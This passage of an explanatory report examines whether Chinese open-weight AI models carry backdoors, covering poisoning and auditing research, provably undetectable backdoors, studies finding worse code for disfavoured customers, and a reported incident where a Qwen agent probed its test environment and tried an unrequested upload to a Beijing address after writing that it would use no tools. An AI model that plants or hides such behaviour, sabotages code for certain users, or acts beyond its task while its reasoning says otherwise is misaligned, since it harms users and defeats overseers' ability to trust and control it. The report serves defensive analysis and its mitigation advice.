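Tools that examine a model's internal activity helped with some models but did worse than the best prompt-based tools. Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the agent found the behaviour in 83% to 87% of investigations when the model had learned it from documents describing it. The gains were much smaller when the model had learned from demonstrations. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the agent, which sometimes neglected the tool or failed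 to draw the right conclusion.

Some of these behaviours are easier to find through ordinary conversation than others. Just by talking to the models, the agent identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17. A backdoor that appears only in response to a secret trigger would presumably be even harder to find.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise in detecting models that deliberately do badly on tests, and warns against reading too much into results like these. The exercise used only ten models and one team of investigators, too few to estimate how often a method would succeed. Several methods looked promising only after the researchers knew which models were underperforming, which is weak evidence that the methods would have worked without that knowledge.

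### Checking the training records

If a developer supplies the training data and a record of how it used that data, an inspector can search for poisoned examples directly instead of trying to infer them from the finished model. Most open-weight developers don't publish this material, and an attacker with access to the data may have deleted the evidence.

Even complete records are hard to check. In the poisoning study by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a model trained on 260 billion tokens. If every document in that dataset were as long as the poisoned ones, about one in 619,000 would be poisoned. An inspector picking documents at random would need to read nearly 1.9 million for a 95% chance of seeing a poisoned one. Software can search them all, but the people running it need some idea of what a poisoned document looks like.

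The inspector also has to trust that the records are complete and match the model. The most direct check would be to repeat the training, which for a leading model would cost about as much as building it. Records from a cooperative developer are therefore most useful for finding poison that an outsider slipped in, and less useful if the developer is the suspect.

### Why planted backdoors may be easier to find

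Nearly all the evidence for these methods comes from backdoors that researchers planted, often in the same few ways and mostly in small models. Many of these backdoors make the model output a fixed phrase, which makes success easy to score but isn't what a spy would want. A backdoor that made the model add a plausible flaw to a few programs would be much harder for an inspector to notice.

Planting a behaviour by brief fine-tuning may leave marks that a detector picks up. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that audit results can vary significantly with how the researchers trained the model, and that it is unclear whether success with planted behaviours carries over to natural ones. Haselhorst and colleagues found some evidence that it may not. When they applied their method to political censorship in two released Chinese models, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek, the signal was much weaker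 than for any of the planted backdoors. The comparison could not show whether anyone had intended the censorship.

A capable adversary can read the published research and choose a backdoor that existing tools were not designed to find. Hughes and colleagues say that the most dangerous triggers would rely on the model's awareness of its situation instead of particular words, and their collection includes none of these. Good results against planted backdoors show that a method can work, but they don't measure how often it would succeed against someone trying to evade it.

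### Backdoors that no inspector could find

Cryptographers have shown that some backdoors are undetectable in principle. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two main results about classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories, such as loan applications into approvals and rejections.

One result concerns an inspector who can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. A malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any such model using a digital signature, a technique that lets a computer verify who sent a message. The backdoor activates only when an input has a valid signature, which only someone with the secret key can produce. An inspector who found an input that activates it by testing would in effect have forged a signature.

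The other result covers an inspector with full access, including to the weights and the training data. It applies only to certain training methods that begin by choosing random features of the input. The trainer can follow the prescribed method on the prescribed data and still hide a backdoor by tampering with the random choices, so training records that look honest don't guarantee that the model has no backdoor.

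Both proofs rely on standard cryptographic assumptions that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer to solve. If these hold, no general method can detect every backdoor in a classifier. But the proofs don't show that the second kind of backdoor is possible in today's language models, which developers train differently. They also don't show that any released model has one, or that ordinary backdoors are hard to find.

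Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that the most common kind of experimental backdoor can't have this protection. When an attacker plants a backdoor only through the labels on poisoned examples, the model has to learn from those examples which inputs count as triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule about as accurately. The attacker can't prevent this by choosing a rule that is too hard to learn this way, because the model couldn't learn it either.

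Experiments on four language models with 7 billion to 9 billion weights agreed with the proof. The defender could learn the rule when the model could, and both did no better than chance when the rule was cryptographically hard. But the defender needs examples already labelled as triggers, which someone inspecting an unfamiliar model doesn't have. The result is more useful after an incident, when investigators may have some. It also doesn't cover backdoors that a developer builds into the weights by some other means.

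### What a clean scan justifies

How much a clean scan should lower an inspector's suspicion depends on which backdoors are plausible. Suppose an inspector puts the chance of a backdoor at 1% and uses a scanner that catches 87% of backdoors and rarely gives a false alarm. A clean result lowers the chance to about 0.13%. If the scanner catches only half the plausible kinds of backdoor at that rate and misses the rest entirely, the chance falls only to about 0.57%. Nobody has good figures for the starting suspicion or the share of backdoors a scanner covers, so a precise "probability of being safe" on a certificate would be mostly guesswork.

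An inspector can fairly report that a named scanner found no backdoor of the kinds it can detect in a particular file. That is a good reason to prefer the file to an unscanned copy from an unknown source, since a scan may well catch crude tampering by someone who modified the model. The result doesn't apply to versions fine-tuned later, and it gives the least assurance against a skilled developer who controlled the training from the start.

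Fedasiuk, who favours a certification scheme for weights, accepts that "no certification can guarantee the absence of a backdoor", even in a medium-sized model. Haselhorst and colleagues give the same warning about their own method. An organisation that a backdoor would seriously harm therefore can't rely on a clean scan alone when deciding whether to give the model confidential files or use its code without review. It also has to limit what the model can access and do.

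## What tests of Chinese models have found

Most public evidence about Chinese models comes from giving them tasks and comparing the results, which is simpler than searching their weights for a backdoor. Much of this testing concerns code the models write, and flaws in that code can do harm even if the model runs on the user's own computers.

### Code that varies with the customer

Three companies report that Chinese models write less secure code for some customers than for others. CrowdStrike, an American security firm, describes its tests of DeepSeek's R1 model in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). Booz Allen, a large US government contractor, compared four Chinese models with an American one in *What's in America's Code?* (2026). Hirundo, a company that alters Chinese models to remove their political slant, reported on Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder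 in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026).

| | CrowdStrike | Booz Allen | Luria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model distilled from it | Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Qwen3-Coder, a compact version |
| Sample | 30,250 prompts per model | More than 2,800 trials, 1,016 of them scored for flaws | 190 apps for each named customer |
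| How the testers found flaws | Another language model judged the code | Several methods, including automated scanners | Working attacks on the finished app |
| Main result | Vulnerable code rose from 19% to 27.2% of answers | Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose 130% | Apps 19% more likely to be hackable |
| Comparison from outside China | Two Western open models | Claude Opus 4.6 | None |
| Commercial interest | Sells security products | Sells AI evaluation and government technology work | Sells the remedy |

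CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks and added a short description of the customer, such as "a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan", to the model's standing instructions. It used 121 variations and sent every prompt five times. The description was irrelevant to the tasks, so it should not have affected the code.

R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases with no description, and in 27.2% of cases when the code was described as being for an industrial control system in Tibet. That is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms, which CrowdStrike calls "almost 50%".

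Each variation covered 250 prompts, so 27.2% is 68 answers. If the 19% also comes from 250 answers, the difference is about 20 answers. In a single comparison of independent answers, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. But CrowdStrike could make 120 such comparisons, and about six would be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if the added wording had no effect. Chance explains the whole pattern less well, because mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong (a spiritual movement banned in China) all made the code significantly less secure. The smaller model, which was trained on R1's answers, often showed even larger differences.

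The scoring may also have introduced errors. A person checked the judge model's verdicts on 85 answers and found that the judge was right about vulnerable code 91% of the time. Random mistakes would mostly hide a real difference. However, code written for a Uyghur group may well mention Uyghurs, and the name could affect the judge's verdicts, as it might affect R1's code. The 85 checked answers, spread over 121 variations, are too few to rule this out.

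CrowdStrike also asked R1 for a complete web app for Uyghurs, using a prompt that combined several sensitive details. The app stored passwords and had an administration page that anyone could open. Each time CrowdStrike repeated the request, the resulting app had severe flaws. Apps for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

### American customers and Qwen3-Coder

In May 2026, Booz Allen had the models write, check and modify software, and compared prompts that mentioned a US government agency with prompts that named no customer. When the prompt mentioned an agency, Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130%, while MiniMax's and DeepSeek's rose by 20% or less. Kimi's score did not change, and Claude's fell by 18%.

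The 130% is a relative change in a composite score, so it does not mean that attackers could break into more than twice as many programs. Kimi, a Chinese model, had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five models, below Claude's, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. Booz Allen still concludes that Chinese models produced less secure code "in general".

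Booz Allen completed 3,389 runs, but refusals left only 1,016 to score for vulnerabilities, according to its technical appendix. Spread evenly over five models and 27 descriptions of the customer, that would be seven or eight programs for each combination. Refusals can also bias the comparison. If a model refuses the hardest requests from one customer but attempts them for another, the two sets of finished programs will differ in difficulty.

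Some of the prompts differed in more than the customer. In one part of the study, the neutral prompt described a senior software engineer, while the American one described an engineer at a defence contractor who had to meet named security standards and took pride in secure code. Any difference in results between the two could come from the security advice instead of the nationality. The Chinese prompt was a closer match for the American one because it also mentioned standards and security reviews. The 130% figure appears to come from a shorter prompt that avoids this problem by only naming an American agency, but it was still compared with a prompt that named no customer. Comparing it with the prompt for a Chinese government agency, which was also among the 27 descriptions, would better test whether the model treats Americans worse.

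Hirundo's experiment was narrower and in some ways cleaner. Luria asked Qwen3-Coder to build the same web service each time, changing only the phrase that named the customer. Users of the service sign up, log in and store a secret. The task came from BaxBench, a public benchmark that runs each app and attacks it with ready-made exploits. A flaw counted only if an attack succeeded, which is better evidence than a judge model's rating. BaxBench's own ranking leaves out apps that fail a full check of their functions, but Hirundo included every app that ran because this compact model rarely passes that check.

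An app for an American defence contractor was 19% more likely to be hackable than one for a Chinese defence contractor. As worded, this is a relative difference, so the absolute gap depends on how many of the Chinese contractor's apps were hackable. If 50% were, the American contractor's rate would be 59.5%, a gap of 9.5 percentage points. If 20% were, the gap would be only 3.8 points. The strength of the evidence also depends on this rate. With 190 apps for each customer, a 19% relative difference would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if more than about half of the Chinese contractor's apps were hackable.

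Luria reports two other gaps. When the customer was a group campaigning for democracy in Hong Kong, the risk that one user could see all the others' secrets was 28% higher. When the prompt also asked for secure code, the American contractor's apps were 27% more likely to be hackable than a neutral customer's. That comparison included only 70 apps for the contractor. The three gaps involve different customers and two measures. Unless Hirundo chose these comparisons in advance, it may have picked them partly because the differences happened to be large.

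### Hirundo's claim to have removed the effect

Hirundo then altered the weights to remove what Luria calls the model's "CCP alignment", its tendency to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line. All three gaps disappeared, and on ten other coding tasks the altered model built working apps as often as the original. Luria presents this as proof that the effect is in the weights and that removing the political alignment eliminates it.

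CrowdStrike had already given good reason to think the effect came from R1's weights. It ran the published weights directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app or online service could not have affected the results. Hirundo's new evidence fits the idea that political training weakened the code, but altering a model's weights for any purpose can change how it writes programs. Hirundo could test its explanation by retraining a second copy to the same extent on unrelated material. If the gaps vanished from that copy too, the political alignment would not be the reason. A gap measured on a few hundred apps can also shrink by chance when the test is repeated.

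### Whether anyone has replicated the results

The three studies support each other only loosely. Booz Allen tested a newer DeepSeek model than CrowdStrike did, and emphasised American agencies instead of groups that Beijing persecutes. Hirundo and Booz Allen both found a gap in Qwen3-Coder, but the 19% and 130% figures come from different measures and comparisons. No outside team appears to have repeated any of the studies with the same model, prompts and scoring.

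Together, the tests make it fairly likely that the code some Chinese models write varies with the customer. They provide much less information about how large the effect is in ordinary work, or whether it persists in newer versions. Booz Allen describes its results as a snapshot from a single experiment, but also uses them to argue for a ban.

### The upload attempt by a Qwen model

On 26 October 2026 the Canadian company Cohere reported behavior that looked more like spying. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a file from a closed test environment to a storage address in Beijing, according to Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*. Alibaba had published the model's weights in August, and the model had more than three million downloads by late October, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*.

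Qwen3.8 was working as an agent on a Microsoft benchmark of tasks for security analysts, and had to write a rule to detect someone downloading and running malicious code. Instead, it listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer tools the machine had and read some network settings. It then tried to send a test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address and checked whether the upload had worked, according to *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026). The environment had no outside connection, so no data left it.

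Just before this, the model had written in its reasoning that it would use no tools. It had also made up an earlier conversation, according to Cornelißen, citing The Register. Whatever the cause, a company can't rely on an agent's written reasoning to predict what the agent will do, so it has to check the commands themselves.

The string was only test text. Franzen (2026) notes in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* that the upload did not include the list of files or the network settings. But Cohere warned that on a developer's laptop, the request would have reached the foreign server before anyone noticed.

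Cohere saw the behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000. At that rate, there could be up to 100 such attempts a week on a service whose agents take 10 million actions a week. When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct rule. Behaviour this rare would usually not recur in a second run, so this is weak evidence that the problem has gone away. It does show that the prompt does not trigger the behaviour every time.

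### What the follow-up tests measured

To look for a cause, Cohere used a technique called prefilling. It gave the model the start of the model's own earlier work, including part of a command, and had it write the rest hundreds of times. In 23% to 36% of the completions, the model wrote an internal address from which cloud servers fetch their temporary access keys, which Cohere interpreted as an attempt to obtain credentials. Constantin reports that in another test, a small addition to the unfinished command raised the share of completions with a web address from 4% to 92%, and the share with an address on Cohere's watchlist from 0.5% to 23%.

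These percentages are far higher than one in 100,000 because they measure how the model finishes a network command after being given part of it. They don't show how often it would start one. Cohere says the original attempt happened without prefilling.

Three days later, the security firm Check Point published its own replays. *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026) reports that the firm repeated the moment of the upload 64 times. *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026) gives the details. Check Point started each replay after the test string and let the model fill in the destination. The replays produced 52 different destinations, some of them invalid or apparently on the local machine. In another experiment, Check Point reversed the order of two file-transfer tools listed in an earlier command, which changed how often the model went on to write a network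 command.

A backdoor built to steal files would normally send them to a destination its owner controls. The 64 attempts used 52 destinations, which is hard to reconcile with a single fixed collection point, at least in this context. But all of Check Point's replays began after the model had decided to use a tool, so, as Wes points out, they can't measure how often it would make that decision on a fresh task. They also don't establish intent. Check Point sells security products for AI agents, so it benefits from concern about agents in general, though less obviously from clearing Alibaba.

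The original destination is also in doubt. When VentureBeat, for which Franzen writes, queried the storage address, Alibaba's service returned a message that the storage area did not exist. It may have existed during Cohere's test, but nobody has established who, if anyone, controlled it then.

### What outside researchers made of it

Adam Karvonen, a researcher at Truthful AI, wrote in an X post quoted by Franzen that he was "guessing it's a training artifact". Other developers suggested that the model had generated harmless network traffic to test its detection rule, which could explain why it tried a file transfer at all. But Franzen notes that the task was to write a rule that detects downloads, and nobody had asked for an upload to an outside address.

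A habit left over from training would better explain the choice of address. Developers train agents by rewarding them for completing tasks in many simulated workplaces. If Alibaba's simulations often saved files to Alibaba's cloud, the model could have learned to do the same elsewhere. Eugene Cheah, an AI developer, asked whether people would be equally suspicious of a Cohere model that wrote code pointing back to Cohere's training environment.

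Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang said that the company's own models had also picked up strange habits in training, and that "It's really hard to assign intention or motivation", according to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026). After developers asked for more evidence, Cohere released a record of the incident and a script for repeating its completion tests. One early sceptic who examined this material found strong evidence that Qwen can invent suspicious addresses, but no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor or that the model was deliberately hiding its intentions.

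Alibaba had not answered VentureBeat or The Register when Cornelißen wrote, the day after the announcement. Reuters could not reach the company outside business hours (*Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*, 2026). An explanation from Alibaba would be useful mainly if it included records of the training environments, since the company could issue the same denial whether or not it had planted anything.

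Cohere sells its own models to businesses and governments as an alternative to foreign ones, and its post promotes those models. This is a reason to check its interpretation carefully, but a weaker reason to doubt that the upload attempt happened, because Cohere published the record and most critics dispute what it means.

### Censorship and hijacking

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, has measured other weaknesses in Chinese models that are easy to confuse with backdoors. In 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that the DeepSeek models were far more vulnerable than the American models to hijacking and jailbreaking, and repeated inaccurate Communist Party narratives four times as often.

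Anyone can try to hijack an agent through the text it reads, without a planted trigger. A developer that neglects this kind of security exposes its users to every attacker and gains no private access for itself. The weakness also varies among Chinese models, since GLM-5.2 withstood the publicly known attacks that CAISI tried.

Censorship is easier to measure because it appears in the model's answers. In November 2025, CAISI asked Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking questions on which the Chinese Communist Party has known talking points, and measured the average share of those points that its answers matched. The share was about 26% in Chinese, similar to the result for DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. It was 7% in English and lower in Spanish and Arabic.

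Kimi's behaviour therefore depends on a condition, the language of the question, but anyone can discover this by asking the same question in two languages. The result is good evidence of political influence on the model's answers, but it doesn't show whether the model writes sabotaged code or sends files abroad. The results CAISI published in May 2026 for a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, cover ability and cost but not hijacking, censorship or backdoors.

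CAISI sells no products, but it is part of a government that wants American AI to stay ahead. It publishes its scores and methods, so its findings are easier to check than most of the companies' results.

Political influence can also affect whether a model writes code at all. R1 refused 45% of CrowdStrike's requests to write code for Falun Gong, while the Western models almost always complied. Sometimes R1 planned a full answer in its reasoning and then replied only that it couldn't help. This refusal came from the weights and was visible to the user, although CrowdStrike's term for it, an "intrinsic kill switch", suggests remote control.

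Booz Allen tested refusals with 20 requests on behalf of American agencies, with either China or Russia as the subject. It says that the Chinese models refused the China version and accepted the Russia version "in all cases". That can't be literally true, because its reported refusal rates for requests about China range from 8% for DeepSeek to 80% for MiniMax. The contrast with Russia is still useful, since a model that avoided all military work would refuse both versions.

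### Four explanations

A developer could have designed its model to write worse code for chosen targets. The pattern in these tests broadly suits Beijing's interests, and a small effect would be easier to deny than an obvious one. But an attacker would gain little from it. R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time even for customers who mentioned nothing sensitive, so the attacker would get only a modest increase in ordinary flaws and would still have to find each one. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 specifically to produce insecure code. Booz Allen says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws on purpose, and reports in its appendix that the models "did not generate backdoors". Luria nevertheless describes both companies' findings as "early evidence of backdoors".

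CrowdStrike's preferred explanation is a side effect of political training. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". A model trained to speak badly of Falun Gong might come to associate the name with negative behaviour in general, including careless programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly elsewhere. Hirundo's result fits this explanation, but its experiment lacked the control needed to make the result convincing.

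A third possibility is that the model learned the associations from ordinary text, without any political training. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, summarises an earlier CrowdStrike result in which DeepSeek also wrote more flawed code for the Islamic State. Nearly everyone opposes that group, including Beijing, and hostile descriptions of it are common on the web in many languages. General safety training could have the same effect if a model's training to refuse conflicts with its training to help. In one of Booz Allen's examples, MiniMax cited a rule against military assistance in its reasoning but still wrote the code, and a scanner flagged more problems in it than in any of MiniMax's other politically charged tests.

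The fourth explanation, agent error, applies to the upload. An agent that misunderstands its task or repeats a habit from training can send a file to the wrong place without anyone having planned it. The invented conversation, the meaningless test string and the scattered destinations all fit agent error better than spying. They don't rule out a backdoor that Cohere only partly triggered, but the published evidence can be explained without one.

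The code results seem more likely to come from a side effect of training or from associations in the data than from deliberate sabotage. Existing studies can't separate the first two explanations, and both may contribute. The table shows what further tests could reveal.

| Test | Deliberate sabotage | Side effect of political training | Associations in ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the same tasks on a version that has only had pretraining | No difference between customers, unless the developer poisoned the pretraining data | Little or no difference | The difference is already there |
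| Name groups that are unpopular elsewhere but of no interest to Beijing | No difference | Little difference | Similar differences |
| Examine the flaws | One kind of exploitable flaw may keep recurring | A mixture of ordinary mistakes | A mixture of ordinary mistakes |
| Search the developer's training data | Examples that pair the target with flawed code | Political examples, mostly without code | Neither |

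None of these tests is decisive alone. A pretrained-only model often writes bad code for everyone, which could hide a difference in how it treats particular users, and a careful saboteur would vary the flaws. The training data would be the best evidence, but the developers have not published it.

Investigating the upload would require different tests. An investigator could run the original kind of task a few million times without prefilling, place harmless decoy secrets on some of the machines, and check whether the model tries to send them. If uploads were more common on the machines with decoys and went to one working address, that would be strong evidence that someone designed the behavior. Alibaba could help by showing whether its training environments used similar storage addresses.

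As of early December 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed that the developer of any major Chinese model had planted a backdoor in it. In the nearest documented case, a security researcher with no connection to DeepSeek reportedly placed text in public code repositories to get around R1's refusals.

### Whether American models received the same tests

CrowdStrike ran its prompts on two Western open models. It reported their baseline results and said the models rarely refused to write code for Falun Gong, but it gave no figures for how the security of their code changed with the customer, so readers can't tell how much of R1's 8-point increase is specific to R1. CrowdStrike says other models may have similar biases with their own sensitive words.

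Booz Allen tested only one American model, Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote more secure code when the customer was the US government. So Claude's code also varied with the customer, in favor of the one Booz Allen cares about. The cause may be innocent, such as a habit of taking extra care over government work. One model is also weak evidence about a country's industry, especially when the Chinese models differed so much from each other.

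Hirundo compared Qwen3-Coder only with an altered version of the same model. Franzen notes that Cohere published no equivalent results for Llama, OpenAI's gpt-oss, other Chinese models or Cohere's own, so nobody knows whether Qwen's tendency to upload is unusual. Unauthorised network activity isn't confined to Chinese models, and the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face did far more damage than the blocked upload of a test string.

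CAISI tested American models for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, and they scored much lower than DeepSeek's. Its published comparison does not include a similar test for the American government's preferred narratives. None of the three code studies has reported whether American models write worse software for a Chinese ministry, or for a company under American sanctions, than for a neutral customer. A fair comparison would give every model the same tasks, for customers each government favours and customers it dislikes, and would hide the names of the model and the customer from whoever scores the code.

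## How users and governments are responding

Researchers can't yet explain why some Chinese models write worse code for certain customers, or why one tried to upload a file. An organisation deciding whether to use such a model can't prove that it has no hidden behaviour, but can deploy the model so that bad behaviour does little damage.

### What self-hosting solves

A company that uses DeepSeek's own service sends its questions and documents to DeepSeek's servers. If the company instead downloads the weights and runs them on its own machines, or on machines rented from an American cloud company, the data need not reach DeepSeek, and DeepSeek can't change the model or switch it off. Airbnb, for example, runs customised Qwen models on US-based servers. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the congressional committees that investigated the company accept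 that US hosting makes user data much less likely to go straight to China.

Self-hosting a model does not change its weights, so any behaviour built into them remains. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security essay by a former official who led the State Department's AI diplomacy, points out that a locally hosted Chinese model can still repeat the Communist Party's positions and follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document.

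Well-known American companies may rent out models that no one has vetted. Microsoft said it had tested DeepSeek's R1 before offering it. But it now states in its documentation that models it does not sell directly, including Chinese open-weight ones, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", and it leaves safety testing to the customer.

### Limiting what the model can do

Network isolation is meant to stop a model from sending data out. An administrator runs the model on a machine that has no internet access or can reach only a short list of approved addresses. Isolation stopped the Qwen upload in Cohere's test. Chinese military planners also want it for some of their systems, and one of their projects specifies an offline network for models from four Chinese companies. However, many agents are less useful without web access, and data can still leak through an approved address.

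Giving an agent only the files, tools and passwords its current job requires reduces the damage if it misreads its task or obeys an attacker's planted instructions. A model that summarises support calls, for instance, needs the transcript but not the customer's payment details. Amy Chang, who leads AI threat research at Cisco, advises treating every agent as untrusted, whoever built it. In Techstrong TV's *AI Model Provenance and the Limits of Country of Origin*, she reports that common jailbreaks and planted instructions succeed up to 80% or 90% of the time within five turns of conversation.

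Isolation and limited permissions work well together against spying. Matsuoka lists five conditions for stealing information through a backdoor. Isolation removes one of them, a way to send the information out, and limited permissions can remove another, a secret to steal.

Neither measure helps against flawed code, because people will copy the finished program to other machines. The organisation also needs to review the model's code, using automated scanners and people who understand the program. Review is worthwhile even if nobody has planted a flaw. In CrowdStrike's tests, a review that caught four-fifths of the vulnerable programs would cut the share of R1's programs that were vulnerable from 19% to 3.8% for tasks that mentioned no customer, and from 27.2% to 5.4% in the worst case. It would therefore remove far more ordinary flaws than suspicious ones. A reviewer may still miss a subtle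 flaw. Just Security adds that a defence contractor may end up using code written for a start-up, so the first user can't always judge how much review it needs.

Logging helps with failures that are rare or that nobody sees at the time. The organisation records each command, file access and network request, and keeps the record where the agent can't alter it. The agent's own account of its work can't replace this record, as the Qwen upload showed. A log can show what the agent accessed and whether it had done the same thing before, but it doesn't prevent the first incident.

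### Tracing what a model was built from

An organisation also needs to know which model it is running and that model's lineage, the chain of earlier models it was built from. If researchers found a backdoor in a base model, every company using a model built from it would need to check its own version, and few could do so quickly. According to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026), companies rarely record how they alter the models they download.

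A publisher's name can be a poor guide to whose model a product was built on. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) examines Nemotron, a model family from the American chip company NVIDIA. Of the 46 Nemotron models in one catalogue, NVIDIA built 27 on Qwen weights, 10 on its own and nine on Meta's Llama. A second catalogue includes a Nemotron model built on a DeepSeek model that was itself derived from Qwen. NVIDIA discloses all this in its documentation, but someone who sees only "NVIDIA" on a product would probably assume the model was American.

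The researchers, from Cisco and a company called VAIL, tested whether a model's ancestry can still be detected after another company has retrained and renamed it. Cisco's tool compares models' weights, and VAIL's compares models' responses to the same input. For each Nemotron model, the researchers listed the most similar models in the catalogue (15 using Cisco's tool and 100 using VAIL's) and counted how many were Qwen models.

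| Nemotron models built on | Qwen share of most similar models, Cisco | Qwen share of most similar models, VAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen weights | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own weights | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama weights | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| *For comparison: Qwen's share of the whole catalogue* | 12.0% | 14.9% |

If ancestry did not affect which models a model resembles, Qwen's share of the similar models would be close to its share of the catalogue. For the Nemotron models built on Qwen, it was 1.89 times the catalogue share in VAIL's results (28.1 ÷ 14.9) and 1.74 times in Cisco's. Qwen was not overrepresented among the models similar to Google's and Meta's, which have no documented Qwen ancestry.

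These averages don't identify the ancestry of any one model. In VAIL's results, Qwen's share ranged from 0% to 54% for individual models built on Qwen, and from 1% to 38% for those built on NVIDIA's own weights. The researchers also knew the true ancestry from NVIDIA's documents, so the study does not show how well the tools would work if a publisher hid it. VAIL and Cisco both develop tools for tracing lineage and benefit from interest in the problem, although Cisco gives its tool away. Chang and colleagues say a match is a reason to investigate, not proof of descent.

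A ban by country is hard to apply because developers build models on other models' weights. A ban on only the models that Chinese companies publish would miss American models built on Chinese weights, while a ban on every descendant would affect thousands of derivatives whose developers, as Fedasiuk notes, have no connection to Chinese security services. Lawmakers would also have to decide how much Chinese influence counts. For example, NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training text, and Cisco's definition of lineage excludes models whose only link to Qwen is training on such text.

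A ban can also be too broad because the publisher of an open-weight model may be unable to access or update a customer's copy or see the customer's data. Cisco therefore recommends matching each rule to the risk it addresses. A rule against foreign access should depend on who hosts and updates the model, while a rule against inherited behaviour should depend on the model's weights and training.

### The House investigation

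Anysphere, the American company behind the programming tool Cursor, did not volunteer that it had built its main model, Composer 2, on a model from China's Moonshot AI. The public learned of this only after an independent developer identified the original model.

Composer 2 was one of the cases investigated by two committees of the US House of Representatives, the Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. They began in April 2026 by writing to Anysphere and Airbnb, and added the delivery company DoorDash in July. They reviewed company documents, took briefings from all three companies and consulted federal agencies, AI developers and researchers. Their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the report on 20 November.

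The companies' answers show that using Chinese models has become ordinary. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb's Qwen-based systems handle about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it spent at least $5,000 each in computing and running costs. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so sales figures would capture little of this use. The parts of the report that Bot Mutiny reviewed contain no accusation that any of the three companies broke the law.

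The chairmen's foreword, which the House Homeland Security Committee published with the report, compares Chinese models to telephone network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. DoorDash's evidence only partly supports the comparison. The company said that it could take up to six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but that it could switch models for most other uses almost immediately. The chairmen argue more convincingly that derivatives of Chinese models are much harder to find than equipment on a tower. A company may therefore not know that it has a Chinese model to replace.

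The chairmen also worry that developers will raise prices once businesses depend on their models. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 already requires large companies that sell access to models to negotiate a separate agreement. Businesses that have downloaded an earlier model can keep running it when the terms for newer ones change, which gives them some protection that customers of a closed service lack.

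The report's fifth finding, the most relevant to backdoors, warns that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". The report supports this with the research on insecure code and politically sensitive prompts, which makes the warning reasonable but does not establish that anyone planted the behaviour. The report also cites tests of GLM-5.3's hacking ability and the low cost of removing its refusals. Those results concern misuse by whoever holds the weights, and would be just as worrying if the model came from a trusted developer.

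Some of the committees' other evidence is also about misuse. The foreword describes break-ins at several large South Korean banks in September and October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese-made hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The committees also found a Chinese military tender that required DeepSeek for a cyber training facility. The tender shows that the military values the model, but not that copies in American companies contain anything hidden.

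A classified annex accompanies the public report, and the committees received classified briefings. The annex may contain stronger evidence, or it may be classified mostly to protect the sources behind what the public report already describes. Readers without access can't count it as support for either view.

The report makes 12 recommendations. The main ones, according to Bot Mutiny and Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, are to:

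- fund an American programme to develop open-weight models
- set a standard for documenting where models come from
- create an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and other components behind a product
- test Chinese models systematically
- keep Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with narrow exceptions for federal use.

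The proposed ban would let Airbnb and DoorDash keep using Qwen for customer support and similar work. The bill of materials might do more to reduce hidden dependence, because it could show buyers that a product such as Composer 2 was derived from a Chinese model. It would work only if suppliers filled it in honestly, which tools such as Cisco's could help check.

### Restrictions on government use

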